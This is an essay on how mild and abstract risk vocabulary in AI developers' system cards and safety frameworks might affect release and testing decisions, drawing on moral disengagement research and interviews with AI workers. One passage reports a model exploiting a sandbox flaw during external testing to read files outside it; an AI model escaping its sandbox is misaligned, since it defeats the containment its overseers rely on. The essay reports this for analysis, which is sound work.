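# How Euphemistic and Abstract Risk Vocabulary Shapes Decisions Inside AI Developers

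## What words do AI developers use for risk, and how could a word change a decision?

AI developers, the companies that train and release large AI models, describe the dangers of their products in a specialised vocabulary. For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote of "alignment risks" that "we now assess the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low". In everyday words, Anthropic thinks there is a small chance that the model will act against the company's intentions in a way that helps cause a global disaster, and that this chance is bigger than it previously thought.

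The everyday version describes what would happen and what would cause it, though it is no more accurate than the specialised one and neither gives a number. The worry about the specialised version is that people who work with such sentences every day come to feel the harm as less real, less near or less their own doing, and so test less, release sooner or report less. That worry combines three claims. The first is that a word is mild, which anyone can check by reading. The second is that the word changes how people judge a harm, which takes an experiment to test. The third is that the word changed what a company did, and showing that requires a record of the decision, which outsiders rarely have.

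### The decisions and the documents

Before a release, a developer decides which dangerous abilities to test for and how thoroughly. It then decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which restrictions. While a model is training or running internally, staff may have to decide whether to stop it. When something goes wrong, they decide whether to tell anyone outside the company.

Outsiders learn about these decisions mostly from two types of document. A safety framework is a standing policy that lists dangerous abilities in advance and sets a capability threshold for each, the level at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, while Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers "severe risks stemming from high-impact capabilities". A system card accompanies a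 particular model and reports its abilities, its test results and the developer's verdict on its risks. It can also cover a model that the developer chose not to offer to the general public, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview did in April. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports, which cover all its models together.

For each of these documents, someone has judged that the remaining danger is small enough. Google DeepMind (2025) is unusually open about this step and lists "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" among the parts of its assessments.

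### Five kinds of wording

A euphemism replaces a blunter word. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported "regressions in the model's responses to user discussions about suicide and self-harm", and on child safety it saw "room for improvement". "Regression" is a programmer's word for something that used to work better. Put bluntly, the model had got worse at answering people who talk about killing themselves. The company added that new standing instructions to the model had largely dealt with both problems. In the September card, "undesirable responses" to harmful requests means that the model sometimes answered them badly, for instance by helping.

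Abstract terms name a category or a quantity and leave out the people and the injuries. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind looked for scenarios in which the model could give "threat actors" a "meaningful uplift leading to additional expected harm at a severe scale". Uplift is the extra ability, usually to do harm, that a person gains from using an AI model. The scenarios concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the "additional expected harm" is largely deaths and injuries that an attacker could not have caused without the model.

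A safety policy needs categories, so abstraction is not a fault in itself. *Abstracted Away* (2026), a paper on research culture in computer science, calls an abstraction grounded when people deliberately choose which details to drop with its purpose in mind, and ungrounded when they drop details that the purpose needs. Anthropic's label "CB-1", for a level of chemical and biological ability, shows how a term can move from grounded towards ungrounded. On 1 September, the company explained in its summary that a CB-1 model could "help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". Three weeks later, the explanation in the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 was "relating to the synthesis of non-novel weapons", which mentions neither the person nor the help. One example does not establish a trend, but once everyone knows a label, they can easily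 keep using it without its explanation.

Verbal probabilities express likelihood in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses them in headings. One main claim reads "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims or takes actions its developer did not intend. Two of the four supporting claims conclude "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". The stronger main claim may be justified, because several partly independent reasons can together support a stronger conclusion than any one of them alone. But a reader needs numerical probabilities to check this, because words like "unlikely" can't be multiplied.

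Some sentences about risk leave out who is acting. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that "Releasing a model this capable comes with risks" and that the model's capabilities "could be misused to cause serious damage", without identifying who releases the model or who might misuse it. Anthropic first mentions itself in that paragraph when it describes the remedy, in a sentence that begins "We've therefore launched the model with safeguards".

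Some of the vocabulary is stark. Anthropic's September card describes staff who tried, as a test, to design an agent "capable of mass harm", and the word "catastrophic" recurs throughout. Although "catastrophic" sounds harsh, it is as abstract as a bland word can be, because it doesn't specify who would be harmed, how many people or where.

### Three routes from a word to a decision

The word used for a harm might change how bad it seems. During external testing, an Anthropic partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where testers run a model, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident "low severity" and reported it "for transparency". A manager who reads the rating first may be less alarmed by the rest than one who first learns that the model got out of its sandbox. Experiments on wording could test whether people react this way.

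A word can also change a decision without affecting anyone's feelings, because companies attach procedures to it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra announced that the model was the company's first to reach the level "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI tied several measures to that finding, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also restricted who could use the model's strongest hacking abilities. A milder label can lead to less testing. Anthropic wrote that it may skip laborious investigations such as uplift trials for models that "do not push the frontier", because they are unlikely to change the assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 had described that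 model in similar terms, saying it "does not advance our capability frontier". Such a phrase compares the model with others, but it also affects how much work the safety staff have to do.

Finally, a word can imply who is responsible for a harm. OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened Astra's protections against harmful cyber actions, "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". A developer that calls a harm misuse attributes it to the user's intention or conduct, while one that calls it misalignment attributes it to the model. Neither word refers to the company that built and sells the model, and people who do not feel responsible for a harm have less reason to prevent it.

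### The critics of AI vocabulary

The most developed argument against the industry's language concerns double meanings. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) calls polysemy (a word having several related senses) strategic when a speaker benefits from using two of those senses at once. The paper coins the term "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for giving a familiar word a narrow technical definition, letting listeners hear the familiar sense, and retreating to the definition when somebody objects. One example is "alignment", which the public takes to mean moral harmony between machines and human values, while engineers mean success on a measurable stand-in, such as a model of what human raters prefer. Nobody has to intend the misunderstanding, as long as people could foresee it and institutions reward it.

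LaCroix and colleagues observe that when an older program did something its makers had not intended, programmers called that a bug and tried to remove it before the program went into wide use. Developers now call comparable behaviour misalignment and manage it after release. If the new word helped cause this change, it affected decisions about when and how to deal with a whole class of faults. But LaCroix and colleagues write only that the terminology "reflects a shift" in practice. Engineers may have changed their methods first, because a large neural network has no faulty line of code to correct, and adopted the new word afterwards.

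They mainly object to words that make models sound more capable and more human than they are, such as "reasoning" and "introspection", and they blame such words for panic as well as hype. They endorse "colourless" or "sanitized" language with a modest technical meaning, which is the kind of language that people worried about distancing fear will hide harm. The two views conflict less when we consider what a given term leaves out. Both "produces false citations" and "undesirable response" are colourless, but only the first names the fault.

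A separate group, which includes Nicholas Vincent and Ayana Hussain, uses the same term in a study in the journal *AI and Ethics* but applies it more directly to harm. According to Simon Fraser University's *‘Glosslighting’ the public* (2026), the group argues that "the cloud" and "scaling" hide environmental and social harm, and that "hallucination" draws attention away from the companies responsible for false output. The group also objects to "existential risk" because it thinks talk of future disaster distracts from present harm. Vincent calls the language "intentionally confusing", which goes further than LaCroix and colleagues do, but an analysis of terms cannot establish intent.

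In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from safety engineers' definition of a safe system as one free from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI, "safety" has expanded to cover new kinds of harm, systemic injustice and human extinction, as well as milder ones, such as damage to mental wellbeing. They don't say whether this is progress. In Marketplace's *The hidden meanings of the AI industry's favorite words* (2024), the journalist Karen Hao seems to make the opposite complaint, that insiders use "safety" narrowly, for preventing AI from going rogue, while the public assumes it also covers privacy and discrimination. Both can be right, because when a word's meaning has widened across a field, each speaker can still use it for just one part of that meaning. Anthropic's announcement that it had made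 Fable 5 "safe for general use" can be read in any of these ways.

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 454 documents that OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. "Safe" and related words appeared 13 times in the website articles of 2016 and 687 times in those of 2024. In 2024, "risk" appeared 386 times and "ethics" seven times. Only 16 of 424 website articles used any form of "ethics". The article that used it most announced a new compliance chief whose previous job title had contained the word. The yearly figures are raw totals, so the count for almost any word would rise if OpenAI published more. "Safety" is also not obviously a milder word than "ethics". The counts do show which vocabulary OpenAI chose for the public, and Wilfley and colleagues interpret that choice as a narrowing of the subject.

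All of this work examines texts. None of it follows a word into the meeting where somebody decides.

### Which comes first, the word or the decision?

Perhaps the wording only follows the decision. A company weighs the evidence, concludes that a model is fit for release, and then writes the card in mild words that fit that conclusion. If so, blunter wording would not change the decision.

Anthropic's release decisions do not seem to have depended on which probability word it used for risk. Sixteen days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of their card, which had put alignment risk at "low" where the detailed section had "very low". The card had contained both words until then, so the choice between them can hardly have decided the launch. By September the assessment itself had moved from "very low" to "low", but the company still released Fable 5.1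 and then Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who reviews each new card, calls threshold judgements in general "a function of vibes": the company collects data, the numbers go up a little, and then it decides. Mowshowitz considers most of the resulting decisions good. But because these judgements leave so much to discretion, the choice of word could still change one.

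A result in the September card shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run covert influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive", saying that the test seemed saturated, meaning it no longer separates strong models from one another, and that the people the model tried to influence were simulated. Both reasons are reasonable, but a sceptic would want to know whether Anthropic would also have called a low score inconclusive, and whether it had said so before it ran the test.

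Readers cannot answer such questions from published cards, because a card appears with the release, after the decision has been made. Its wording may also have changed during drafting. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, drafted the summary of its own evaluation of Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic could then review and edit the text before METR signed off on it for the card. Dated drafts and internal messages would be better evidence, since they could show whether a label was in use before anyone had decided. A case in which the facts stayed the same but the label changed, and then the decision, would also help. The best evidence would come from an experiment that gave the people who make these decisions the same test results in one of two wordings, assigned at random, and compared their recommendations.

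## What does moral disengagement research say about sanitised language?

In the 1970s, psychologists began to test whether people do more harm when someone describes the harm mildly. Albert Bandura of Stanford University later drew on their results and his own for a theory of how people with ordinary moral standards come to hurt others. He called the process moral disengagement and listed euphemism as one of its eight mechanisms.

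### How self-blame restrains people, and how it fails

*Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes conscience as a three-step process. People watch what they are doing, judge it against their own standards and the circumstances, and then reward or punish themselves with pride or self-contempt. They can foresee these feelings, which restrains them before they act. For example, an engineer tempted to hide a failed test reports it because they expect to feel ashamed of hiding it.

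This restraint works only when something activates it. People can therefore do harm without giving up their standards, as long as they keep those standards from applying to the act in front of them. Bandura lists eight ways of doing so:

| What it works on | Mechanism | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a worthy cause |
| The act | Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm a mild or respectable name |
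| The act | Advantageous comparison | Sets the harm beside something worse |
| The person's own part | Displacement of responsibility | Attributes the harm to an authority's orders |
| The person's own part | Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the harm over a group or a chain of small tasks |
| The consequences | Disregard or distortion of consequences | Avoids, plays down or disputes the evidence of harm |
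| The victim | Dehumanisation | Denies that the victims have human feelings |
| The victim | Attribution of blame | Holds the victims responsible for their own suffering |

Bandura's category of euphemistic labelling includes mild names for harmful things, such as "collateral damage" for dead civilians and the nuclear industry's "energetic disassembly" for an explosion. It also includes sentences that name no agent, which make harm look like the work of nameless forces, and jargon that wrongdoers borrow from a respectable activity, as when President Nixon's aides called a criminal conspiracy a "game plan". Anthropic's remark that a model's capabilities "could be misused" names no agent, although the company was warning of a harm and not excusing one.

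In real cases, the mechanisms of moral disengagement tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell how much the language contributes. Bandura discusses Terpil, an American arms dealer who sold torture equipment to the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin. Terpil spoke of meeting "consumer needs" and traded under the name Intercontinental Technology. He also deliberately avoided learning what his customers did with the goods, and he compared himself with the people at Dow Chemical who sold napalm. Even without the business language, he would still have had these two other means of disengagement.

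The theory also assumes that the conduct is wrong. A surgeon who calls an amputation a "procedure" is not morally disengaging, because the operation helps the patient. Similarly, the phrase "residual risk" is evidence of moral disengagement only if releasing the model was wrong by the developer's own standards, which psychological research can't establish.

### Two experiments from 1975

Bandura relies on an experiment by Diener, Dineen, Endresen, Beaman and Fraser (1975) for the claim that mild words change behaviour. The researchers gave participants an opportunity for physical aggression and described it to some of them under a sanitised label. According to Bandura, people behaved "much more cruelly" under that label than when the act was called aggression. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) cite the same experiment in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral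 Agency* as proof of the "disinhibitory power" of euphemism. Neither article gives the size of the effect.

Of the early experiments, this one comes closest to testing a euphemism for an act, but it may not have isolated the effect of the word. Diener and colleagues' title lists "cognitive set", the frame of mind in which people approach a task, among the things they studied. A description that changes someone's frame of mind can also give them new information. Someone who hears that hitting is part of a game may reasonably conclude that the other player has agreed to it and will not get hurt, and that belief could affect their behaviour as well as the milder name.

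The other experiment, by Bandura, Underwood and Fromson (1975), is better known and more elaborate. Participants acted as supervisors and, on ten occasions, chose the strength of an electric shock to punish a group of problem-solvers for poor work. No one received a shock. Some supervisors set the level alone, while others believed it depended on several people's choices. The researchers described the problem-solvers in humanising terms, in animal-like terms or neutrally. They also varied whether punishment seemed to improve the group's work.

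Supervisors who shared responsibility chose stronger shocks than those who decided alone, and supervisors punished dehumanised people more than humanised ones. Punishment was much harsher when both conditions were present. When punishment failed to improve the work, supervisors facing a dehumanised group raised the shock level steeply. Bandura's explanation is that they took the failure as further proof that the group deserved it. Supervisors' comments about punishment also fitted the theory. Those who decided alone about humanised people uniformly rejected punishment and almost never made excuses for using it, while those who punished dehumanised people collectively often justified it.

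The part about responsibility varied who made the decision, so it does not test language. Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, argues from moral psychology that the complexity of AI technology spreads responsibility in a similar way and can detach practitioners from their moral obligations, but he did not measure this among developers. The part about dehumanisation tests harsh words for the victims. It shows that such words can increase cruelty, but it does not test euphemisms for an act. AI developers rarely insult the people their models might harm and are more likely not to mention them, so the closest match in the experiment is the neutral description. However, Bandura's written summary compares only the two extremes.

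Bandura also draws on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which varied the physical distance between participant and victim. Fewer people obeyed an order to give shocks when they could hear or see the victim, and fewer still when they had to inflict the pain directly. An abstract term might create a similar distance by keeping the victim out of mind, but Milgram did not vary the wording.

There are also doubts about the mechanism. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory studies changed the conditions and counted the shocks but never measured whether participants had excused their own conduct. They write that this step "has been presumed rather than assessed". In *The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing*, a thesis on dehumanisation, Webber (2014) accepted that earlier researchers had found the expected pattern but thought that features of their findings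 "cloud confidence" in a causal interpretation.

### What the workplace surveys measure

Since the 1990s, most researchers have studied moral disengagement with questionnaires, treating it as a habit of mind that is stronger in some people than in others. *Why Employees Do Bad Things* (Moore, Detert and colleagues, 2012) presents a short scale that suits adults in any job. People rate eight statements, one for each mechanism of moral disengagement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

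Only one of the eight concerns euphemistic labelling. Moore and colleagues tested three candidate statements in their first study: "It's okay to gloss over certain facts to make your point", one that excused taking things without permission if "you're just borrowing" them, and one that called leaving out part of the story in a negotiation "just part of the game". People who agree with these statements accept an excuse that contains a mild word. Their answers don't show whether the mild word persuaded them, because nobody asked them to rate the same act under the name "stealing" or "deceiving".

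Moore and colleagues then checked whether the total score predicts bad conduct. In one study, 304 MBA students filled in the scale and later wrote about what they would do as a junior trader whose boss wants a misleading fax sent to a client. Eighteen per cent said they would send it. Each additional point on the seven-point scale slightly more than doubled the odds of that answer. In another, 141 employees completed the scale while their supervisors and co-workers reported how often they behaved unethically. The correlation was 0.47 with the supervisors' reports and 0.52 with the co-workers'. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.)

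Across their four studies of this kind, with 857 people, the average correlation between score and conduct was 0.30, or 0.36 after correction for measurement error. A correlation of 0.30 is modest, since it means that differences in the score account for about 9% of the differences in conduct. But the corrected figure is higher than the 0.27 for Machiavellianism, the best of the older personality measures, after the same correction in an earlier meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others). This ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap.

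A later and much broader meta-analysis by Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, confirmed that people who score higher on moral disengagement commit more misconduct at work. The link was about as strong when disengagement was measured in a particular situation as when it was measured as a lasting trait, which suggests that circumstances may matter as much as personality. Ogunfowora and colleagues also compared individual mechanisms and found that euphemistic labelling was more strongly linked to misconduct than moral justification or diffusion of responsibility. This is the best survey evidence that labelling in particular matters, but they call the conclusion preliminary because few studies had measured the mechanisms separately.

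Most of this misconduct is lying, cheating or petty theft for personal benefit. The suspicion about AI developers is instead that employees accept harm to outsiders for the sake of the company or a mission they believe in, which researchers call unethical pro-organisational behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro-Organisational Behaviour* covers 410 studies and 140,808 people. Moral disengagement helps to explain the behaviour when the organisation puts employees under stress, while identification with the organisation helps to explain it when the organisation attracts them. A devoted employee may therefore harm outsiders mainly out of loyalty, with euphemism having little influence.

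Fida, Skovgaard-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *The suspension of morality in organisations*, studied moral disengagement in organisations rather than individuals. They asked employees whether their organisation excuses bad practices, and gave as an example of euphemism a company that says "we just 'gloss over' certain facts to our customers". Their largest study covered 3,050 workers in 113 organisations. Workers who saw their organisation as morally disengaged were more likely to act unethically on its behalf and to keep quiet about wrongdoing, which is directly relevant to whether staff at an AI developer report a problem. But the study treats the eight mechanisms of moral disengagement, including euphemism, as one dimension, so its result concerns an organisation's excuses as a whole and not just its vocabulary.

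### Why the surveys rarely isolate the word

Bandura and Moore both expected the mechanisms to work together and designed their questionnaires accordingly. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues gave 32 statements, four for each of the eight mechanisms, to 799 schoolchildren aged 10 to 15 near Rome. They found a single common factor rather than eight separate groups of answers. This factor accounted for 16% of the variation, and the researchers added all the answers into one score.

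They did report correlations with delinquency for the four groups in the table above: 0.42 for mechanisms that reframe the act, 0.39 for those that devalue the victim, 0.21 for distorting consequences and 0.19 for obscuring responsibility. The first figure combines euphemism with moral justification and advantageous comparison, so it could be high even if euphemism contributed nothing. The children also used euphemism and advantageous comparison less than the other mechanisms, which the researchers attributed to the mental skill both require. Adults who write risk reports have more of that skill, so the children's answers may understate the effect of euphemism in a company.

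Moore and colleagues considered scoring each mechanism separately, but the two or three statements per mechanism gave results too inconsistent to use. They note that researchers who need a separate measure of one mechanism could still develop it. They did not do so themselves because, if people who accept one kind of excuse usually accept the others, a single score predicts conduct well with very few questions. That is a good reason to use the scale to predict who will misbehave, but the score does not help a company decide whether to rewrite its documents, because a high score could come from any of the eight mechanisms.

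### Ethical fading

Bandura described how people excuse their wrongdoing. In *Ethical Fading* (2004), the business ethics researchers Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick described a process in which people stop noticing the moral side of a decision, so they never feel the need for an excuse. They see a business, legal or engineering problem and solve it by the standards of that field. Tenbrunsel and Messick regard ethical fading as a form of self-deception and list euphemistic language among the things that make it easier.

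Their best-known evidence comes from an earlier paper, *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999). Participants played managers in a polluting industry whose firms had agreed to cut their emissions. Some learned that firms that broke the agreement had little chance of being caught and faced only a small fine. These participants kept the agreement less often than those who faced no penalty, and were more likely to call the choice a business decision rather than an ethical one. The fine may have made breaking a promise look like a cost to weigh against the savings.

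Moore and colleagues cite Tenbrunsel and Messick's experiment as evidence that how people frame a decision affects how ethically they choose. The experiment supports that claim, but it used a penalty, not wording, to change the frame. Tenbrunsel and Messick asked participants how they saw the decision rather than assigning them a description of it. Later researchers have tested wording more directly.

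The idea fits AI developers in one respect. Under a safety framework, staff ask whether a model has reached a level such as CB-1, instead of the more open question of whether it could help someone kill people. They can answer the narrower question as a technical matter, and after enough releases they may stop asking the other. But the level exists because somebody once took the moral question seriously, and a fixed threshold can also restrain a manager who would explain away an open question.

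Fading and disengagement may also be parts of one process. In *Moral Disengagement in Processes of Organizational Corruption*, Moore (2008) proposed that disengagement makes corruption easier by reducing people's awareness that a decision has ethical content. The meta-analysis by Ogunfowora and colleagues fits that proposal, since lower moral awareness accounted for part of the link between disengagement and misconduct, as did weaker moral judgement and less expectation of guilt. By contrast, Moore and Gino (2013) discuss moral neglect and moral justification separately. The distinction matters in practice because a blunt word might help someone notice a harm they had overlooked, but someone who has already seen the harm and excused it can probably find another excuse.

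### A cause, or an excuse made afterwards?

After doing something they regret, people often describe it in mild words. A survey would therefore find more euphemism among wrongdoers even if the euphemism caused none of the wrongdoing.

Bandura describes a prison guard who strapped convicts' legs to the chair at 126 executions by gas and received $35 extra for each. "That was a lot of money for baby-sitting," the guard remarked. The joke could have helped him do the work, but he could equally have come up with it at home, where he said he used to think about the executions until "it was just another job".

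There is evidence that excuses follow misconduct. Shu, Gino and Bazerman (2011) reported in *Dishonest Deed, Clear Conscience* that people disengage more after cheating. Ogunfowora and colleagues found that people who score high on disengagement expect less guilt before misconduct but report more guilt and shame after it. Perhaps they feel more guilt because they do more wrong. Or perhaps guilt drives them to look for excuses, in which case the excuses come after the guilt and don't relieve it very well.

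The surveys give only weak evidence that disengagement comes before misconduct. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues measured the children's attitudes and behaviour within the same few days, so they advise some caution about cause. They compared their model with two rivals in which an aggressive temperament comes first, and both fitted the data much worse. But neither rival represented the possibility that children misbehave first and then make excuses. In one of their studies, Moore and colleagues measured disengagement a month before they asked students about cheating, lying and stealing. However, they asked how often the students had ever done such things, so many of the acts could have come before the first questionnaire. The trader exercise avoids this problem, but it used an imaginary decision.

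Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues reply that experiments have already settled the direction of causation. In the study by Diener and colleagues, participants heard the sanitised label before they acted, so it can't have been an excuse for what they did. This is a good answer to the claim that euphemism is always an afterthought, but it rests on very little evidence about labelling, because most of the other experiments Bandura and colleagues cite varied responsibility or the description of the victims.

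Their theory also allows for both directions at once. Bandura thinks that people disengage gradually. They start with an act that makes them slightly uncomfortable, get used to it, and then do something worse with little distress. An excuse for the first act can therefore make the second easier. A company that releases new models every few weeks repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, so a phrase that staff adopted to feel better about one release would be available for the next.

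Some people use euphemisms they did not choose. A new employee at an AI developer learns to say "residual risk" before having any release to excuse. Even if a predecessor coined the term to ease a bad conscience, the newcomer is much like a participant in the 1975 experiment, who hears someone else's mild name for a harm and then has to decide what to do.

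## How do people who build AI talk about harm at work?

Researchers have interviewed people who build AI about the harm it can do, though rarely at the largest developers. Outsiders learn about conversations inside those companies mainly from journalists, who rely on anonymous sources and people who have resigned. None of these researchers and journalists watched a company decide on a release, and none compared the decisions people make when the same harm is given a milder or blunter name. They can therefore report how AI workers talk about harm, but not whether the words affect what the workers do.

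### Developers of health-care AI

Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022), in *Not in my AI*, looked for signs of moral disengagement in interviews with 40 people who develop predictive software for American health care. Such software might flag patients who seem to have a certain disease, or decide whether an insurer should pay a claim. The team chose 15 software companies, insurers and hospital systems. It contacted 76 people between July 2019 and July 2020, and the 40 who agreed were interviewed by video for an hour. Sixteen of them were senior managers. The interviewers asked about the products' benefits and harms and about regulation. They never asked directly who was responsible for the harms, so participants who talked about responsibility brought it up themselves.

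In a later analysis of the same interviews, the team reported that 70% of the developers had said something morally engaged. Most of these statements showed only that the speaker recognised a moral issue. A smaller number went further, for example by accepting responsibility, dealing with a conflict of interest or seeing an opportunity to act. Few developers described doing anything to prevent harm. One who did had helped steer an analytics team away from predicting what patients would cost, because such predictions are easy to make but can be irrelevant or even harmful.

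Another developer talked about algorithms that decide insurance claims. Engineers judge these by their precision (how many of the cases they flag are correct) and their recall (how many of the true cases they find). Improving one usually makes the other worse, so somebody has to choose a balance. This developer would "rather that people have their claims paid than denied" and would adjust the algorithm to match. The developer added that other people in the business don't understand precision and recall, which gives a data scientist "tremendous powers". The jargon had not distanced this developer from the patients, but it may have distanced the managers, who see a technical setting and don't realise that somebody is choosing whose claims to refuse.

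Some developers acknowledged possible harms but played them down or placed the responsibility elsewhere. Nichol and colleagues sorted their statements into eight types:

| What the speaker minimises | Type | The argument |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | No difference | The harms are the same in health care as in other fields |
| The risk | Status quo is worse | Health care without machine learning is more dangerous |
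| The risk | Risks justified by benefits | The good outweighs the harm |
| The risk | Not in my AI | The hazards belong to other kinds of AI |
| Their own responsibility | ML doesn't make decisions | A clinician makes the final decision |
| Their own responsibility | Off-label use | The problem is what other people do with the product |
| Their own responsibility | Not my job | Someone else has the expertise or the role |
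| Their own responsibility | Regulation prevents harms | The law already deals with it |

These developers mostly gave arguments, and none of the eight types is a euphemism. At least one developer used harsh words, describing "really terrible uses of machine learning" that penalise people of colour and other minorities, but still wanted to continue because the technology has so much to offer medicine. The nearest thing to a mild label came from a developer of software that advises clinicians, who called its output "really just an indicator".

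Some of the arguments may also be correct. If a clinician reviews every prediction, a developer who says so is describing the product and may not be making an excuse. Nichol and colleagues noticed that the arguments resembled moral disengagement but did not claim that Bandura's psychological mechanism was operating in the people they interviewed.

The researchers found almost no overlap between the developers who made engaged statements and those who made disengaged ones, which suggests two kinds of people. Yet two of the participants they quote made both. One said they would probably not have worked for the company without believing that its products benefited patients. The same person recalled raising a possible harm with the company, which discussed it and went ahead. Staff were "sort of okay with that moving forward" because "there's federal laws in place to prevent that from happening".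 This is the closest the interviews come to describing a decision, and the reason the participant gave for it was a legal one.

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020), in *This is Just a Prototype*, came closer to finding a label that works as an excuse. They interviewed software developers in start-up-like settings, who had ethical concerns but thought them irrelevant during development and did not let them affect the work. According to Nichol and colleagues, some of these developers felt no responsibility for a project while it was "just a prototype". But a prototype usually affects fewer people than a finished product, so the developers may have been reacting to the project's stage rather than its label.

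### What surprises do

In *Bright and Dark Imagining* (*Academy of Management Journal*), Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues asked when people inventing something stop to consider whom it might hurt later. They built a theory from what 69 professionals who create AI told them. According to their theory, a surprise during the work leads creators to imagine the future of their idea.

Creators handle moral issues in two ways. In bright imagining, they keep these issues separate from the design, develop the idea with few constraints, and rely on systematic safeguards to deal with any harm. In dark imagining, they make avoiding harm a constraint on the design itself. Suppose a program for reading facial expressions turns out to work on blurred images. A developer engaged in bright imagining might think of patients who cannot speak, keep improving the program, and leave possible abuse to the company's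 review process. A developer engaged in dark imagining might think of police filming a demonstration and redesign the program so that it fails on crowds.

A designer can engage in bright imagining without ignoring harm. A company's safety framework is a systematic safeguard too, and it applies even when the designer is optimistic. But a review that comes after the design can only restrict or reject what the designer has already made. Hagtvedt and colleagues also found that dark imagining can stimulate invention, which contradicts the idea that people must put harm out of their minds to do creative work.

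The study did not examine vocabulary, and creators could mix hopeful and alarming words. One of them, Ellen, found recent progress "intriguing and frightening at the same time" and worried about "bad actors". Still, the study suggests one way a label could matter. If people think about distant harm mainly when something surprises them, a name that makes an odd result sound routine might prevent the surprise. Anthropic's "low severity" rating for the sandbox incident could have had this effect, but nobody has tested the idea, and a strange enough result would probably surprise people whatever it was called.

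There is also evidence that developers can talk differently about patients when they take the patients' perspective. *Machine learning for precision medicine* describes a series of group exercises with developers. In the first two, the developers discussed patients mainly in terms of the data that their health care produces. In the last, researchers asked them to imagine being patients themselves, and they began to make statements with "I". Talking about people as data may therefore be a symptom of distance, and correcting the wording might not remove that distance.

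### Managers who avoid moral words

People who care a great deal about a harm can also describe it in mild words. *The Moral Muteness of Managers* (Bird and Waters, 1989) describes a widespread reluctance among managers to discuss business in ethical terms, even when they act for moral reasons. For example, a manager who wants to withdraw a product because it could kill someone might tell colleagues only that it exposes the company to lawsuits. Bird and Waters argued that managers avoid moral talk because they think it threatens harmony in the organisation, their own effectiveness and their image as powerful people.

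If they are right, outsiders can't infer from a bland document that its writers feel nothing. An employee of an AI developer may be thinking of deaths but write "residual risk" to get the harm discussed, because colleagues will listen to a technical objection and might dismiss a moral one.

But Bird and Waters also thought that, in the long run, moral muteness causes managers stress, leads them to neglect abuses, weakens the authority of ethical standards and produces a kind of amnesia about the ethical side of their work. Muteness would then become distancing, because people would lose sight of the concerns they had stopped mentioning. For example, a new colleague who hears only about lawsuits may never learn that the original worry was about deaths, and so will drop the objection once the lawyers are satisfied.

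*Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026), a field study at a global management consulting firm, shows employees softening their words for a different reason, to protect themselves. Employees first rated their workplace in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of the 44 sessions, depending on what counts as a favourable rating, an employee gave a favourable rating and then voiced a substantial concern. Even when they spoke up, employees softened their concerns, deflected responsibility and limited how much they disclosed. How they protected themselves varied with how legitimate they thought the process was. These employees knew about the problem, so a company that wanted them to speak more frankly would have to make doing so less risky.

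AI developers may have particular trouble finding somewhere to speak in moral terms. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), an article drawing on earlier studies of AI developers, concludes that developers feel responsible for more than their narrow role. But they lack a professional community that could examine their choices, and many workplaces discourage them from acting on their moral views.

### The survey in which 82% stayed silent

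*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) describes a survey by Movchan Agency. Of the AI workers who answered, 82% said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half (54%) had done so more than once. Asked for their reasons, 42% cited fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40% fear of losing equity (shares in the company).

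The 82% figure covers more than safety. It includes anyone who kept quiet about a salesperson exaggerating a product's accuracy, as well as anyone who kept quiet about a model that could help build a weapon. Readers also can't generalise from it without knowing how many people answered, how the agency found them and whom it counted as an AI worker. The definition of an AI worker matters because an engineer at a small firm that adds a chatbot to its website has little to do with release decisions at OpenAI or Anthropic.

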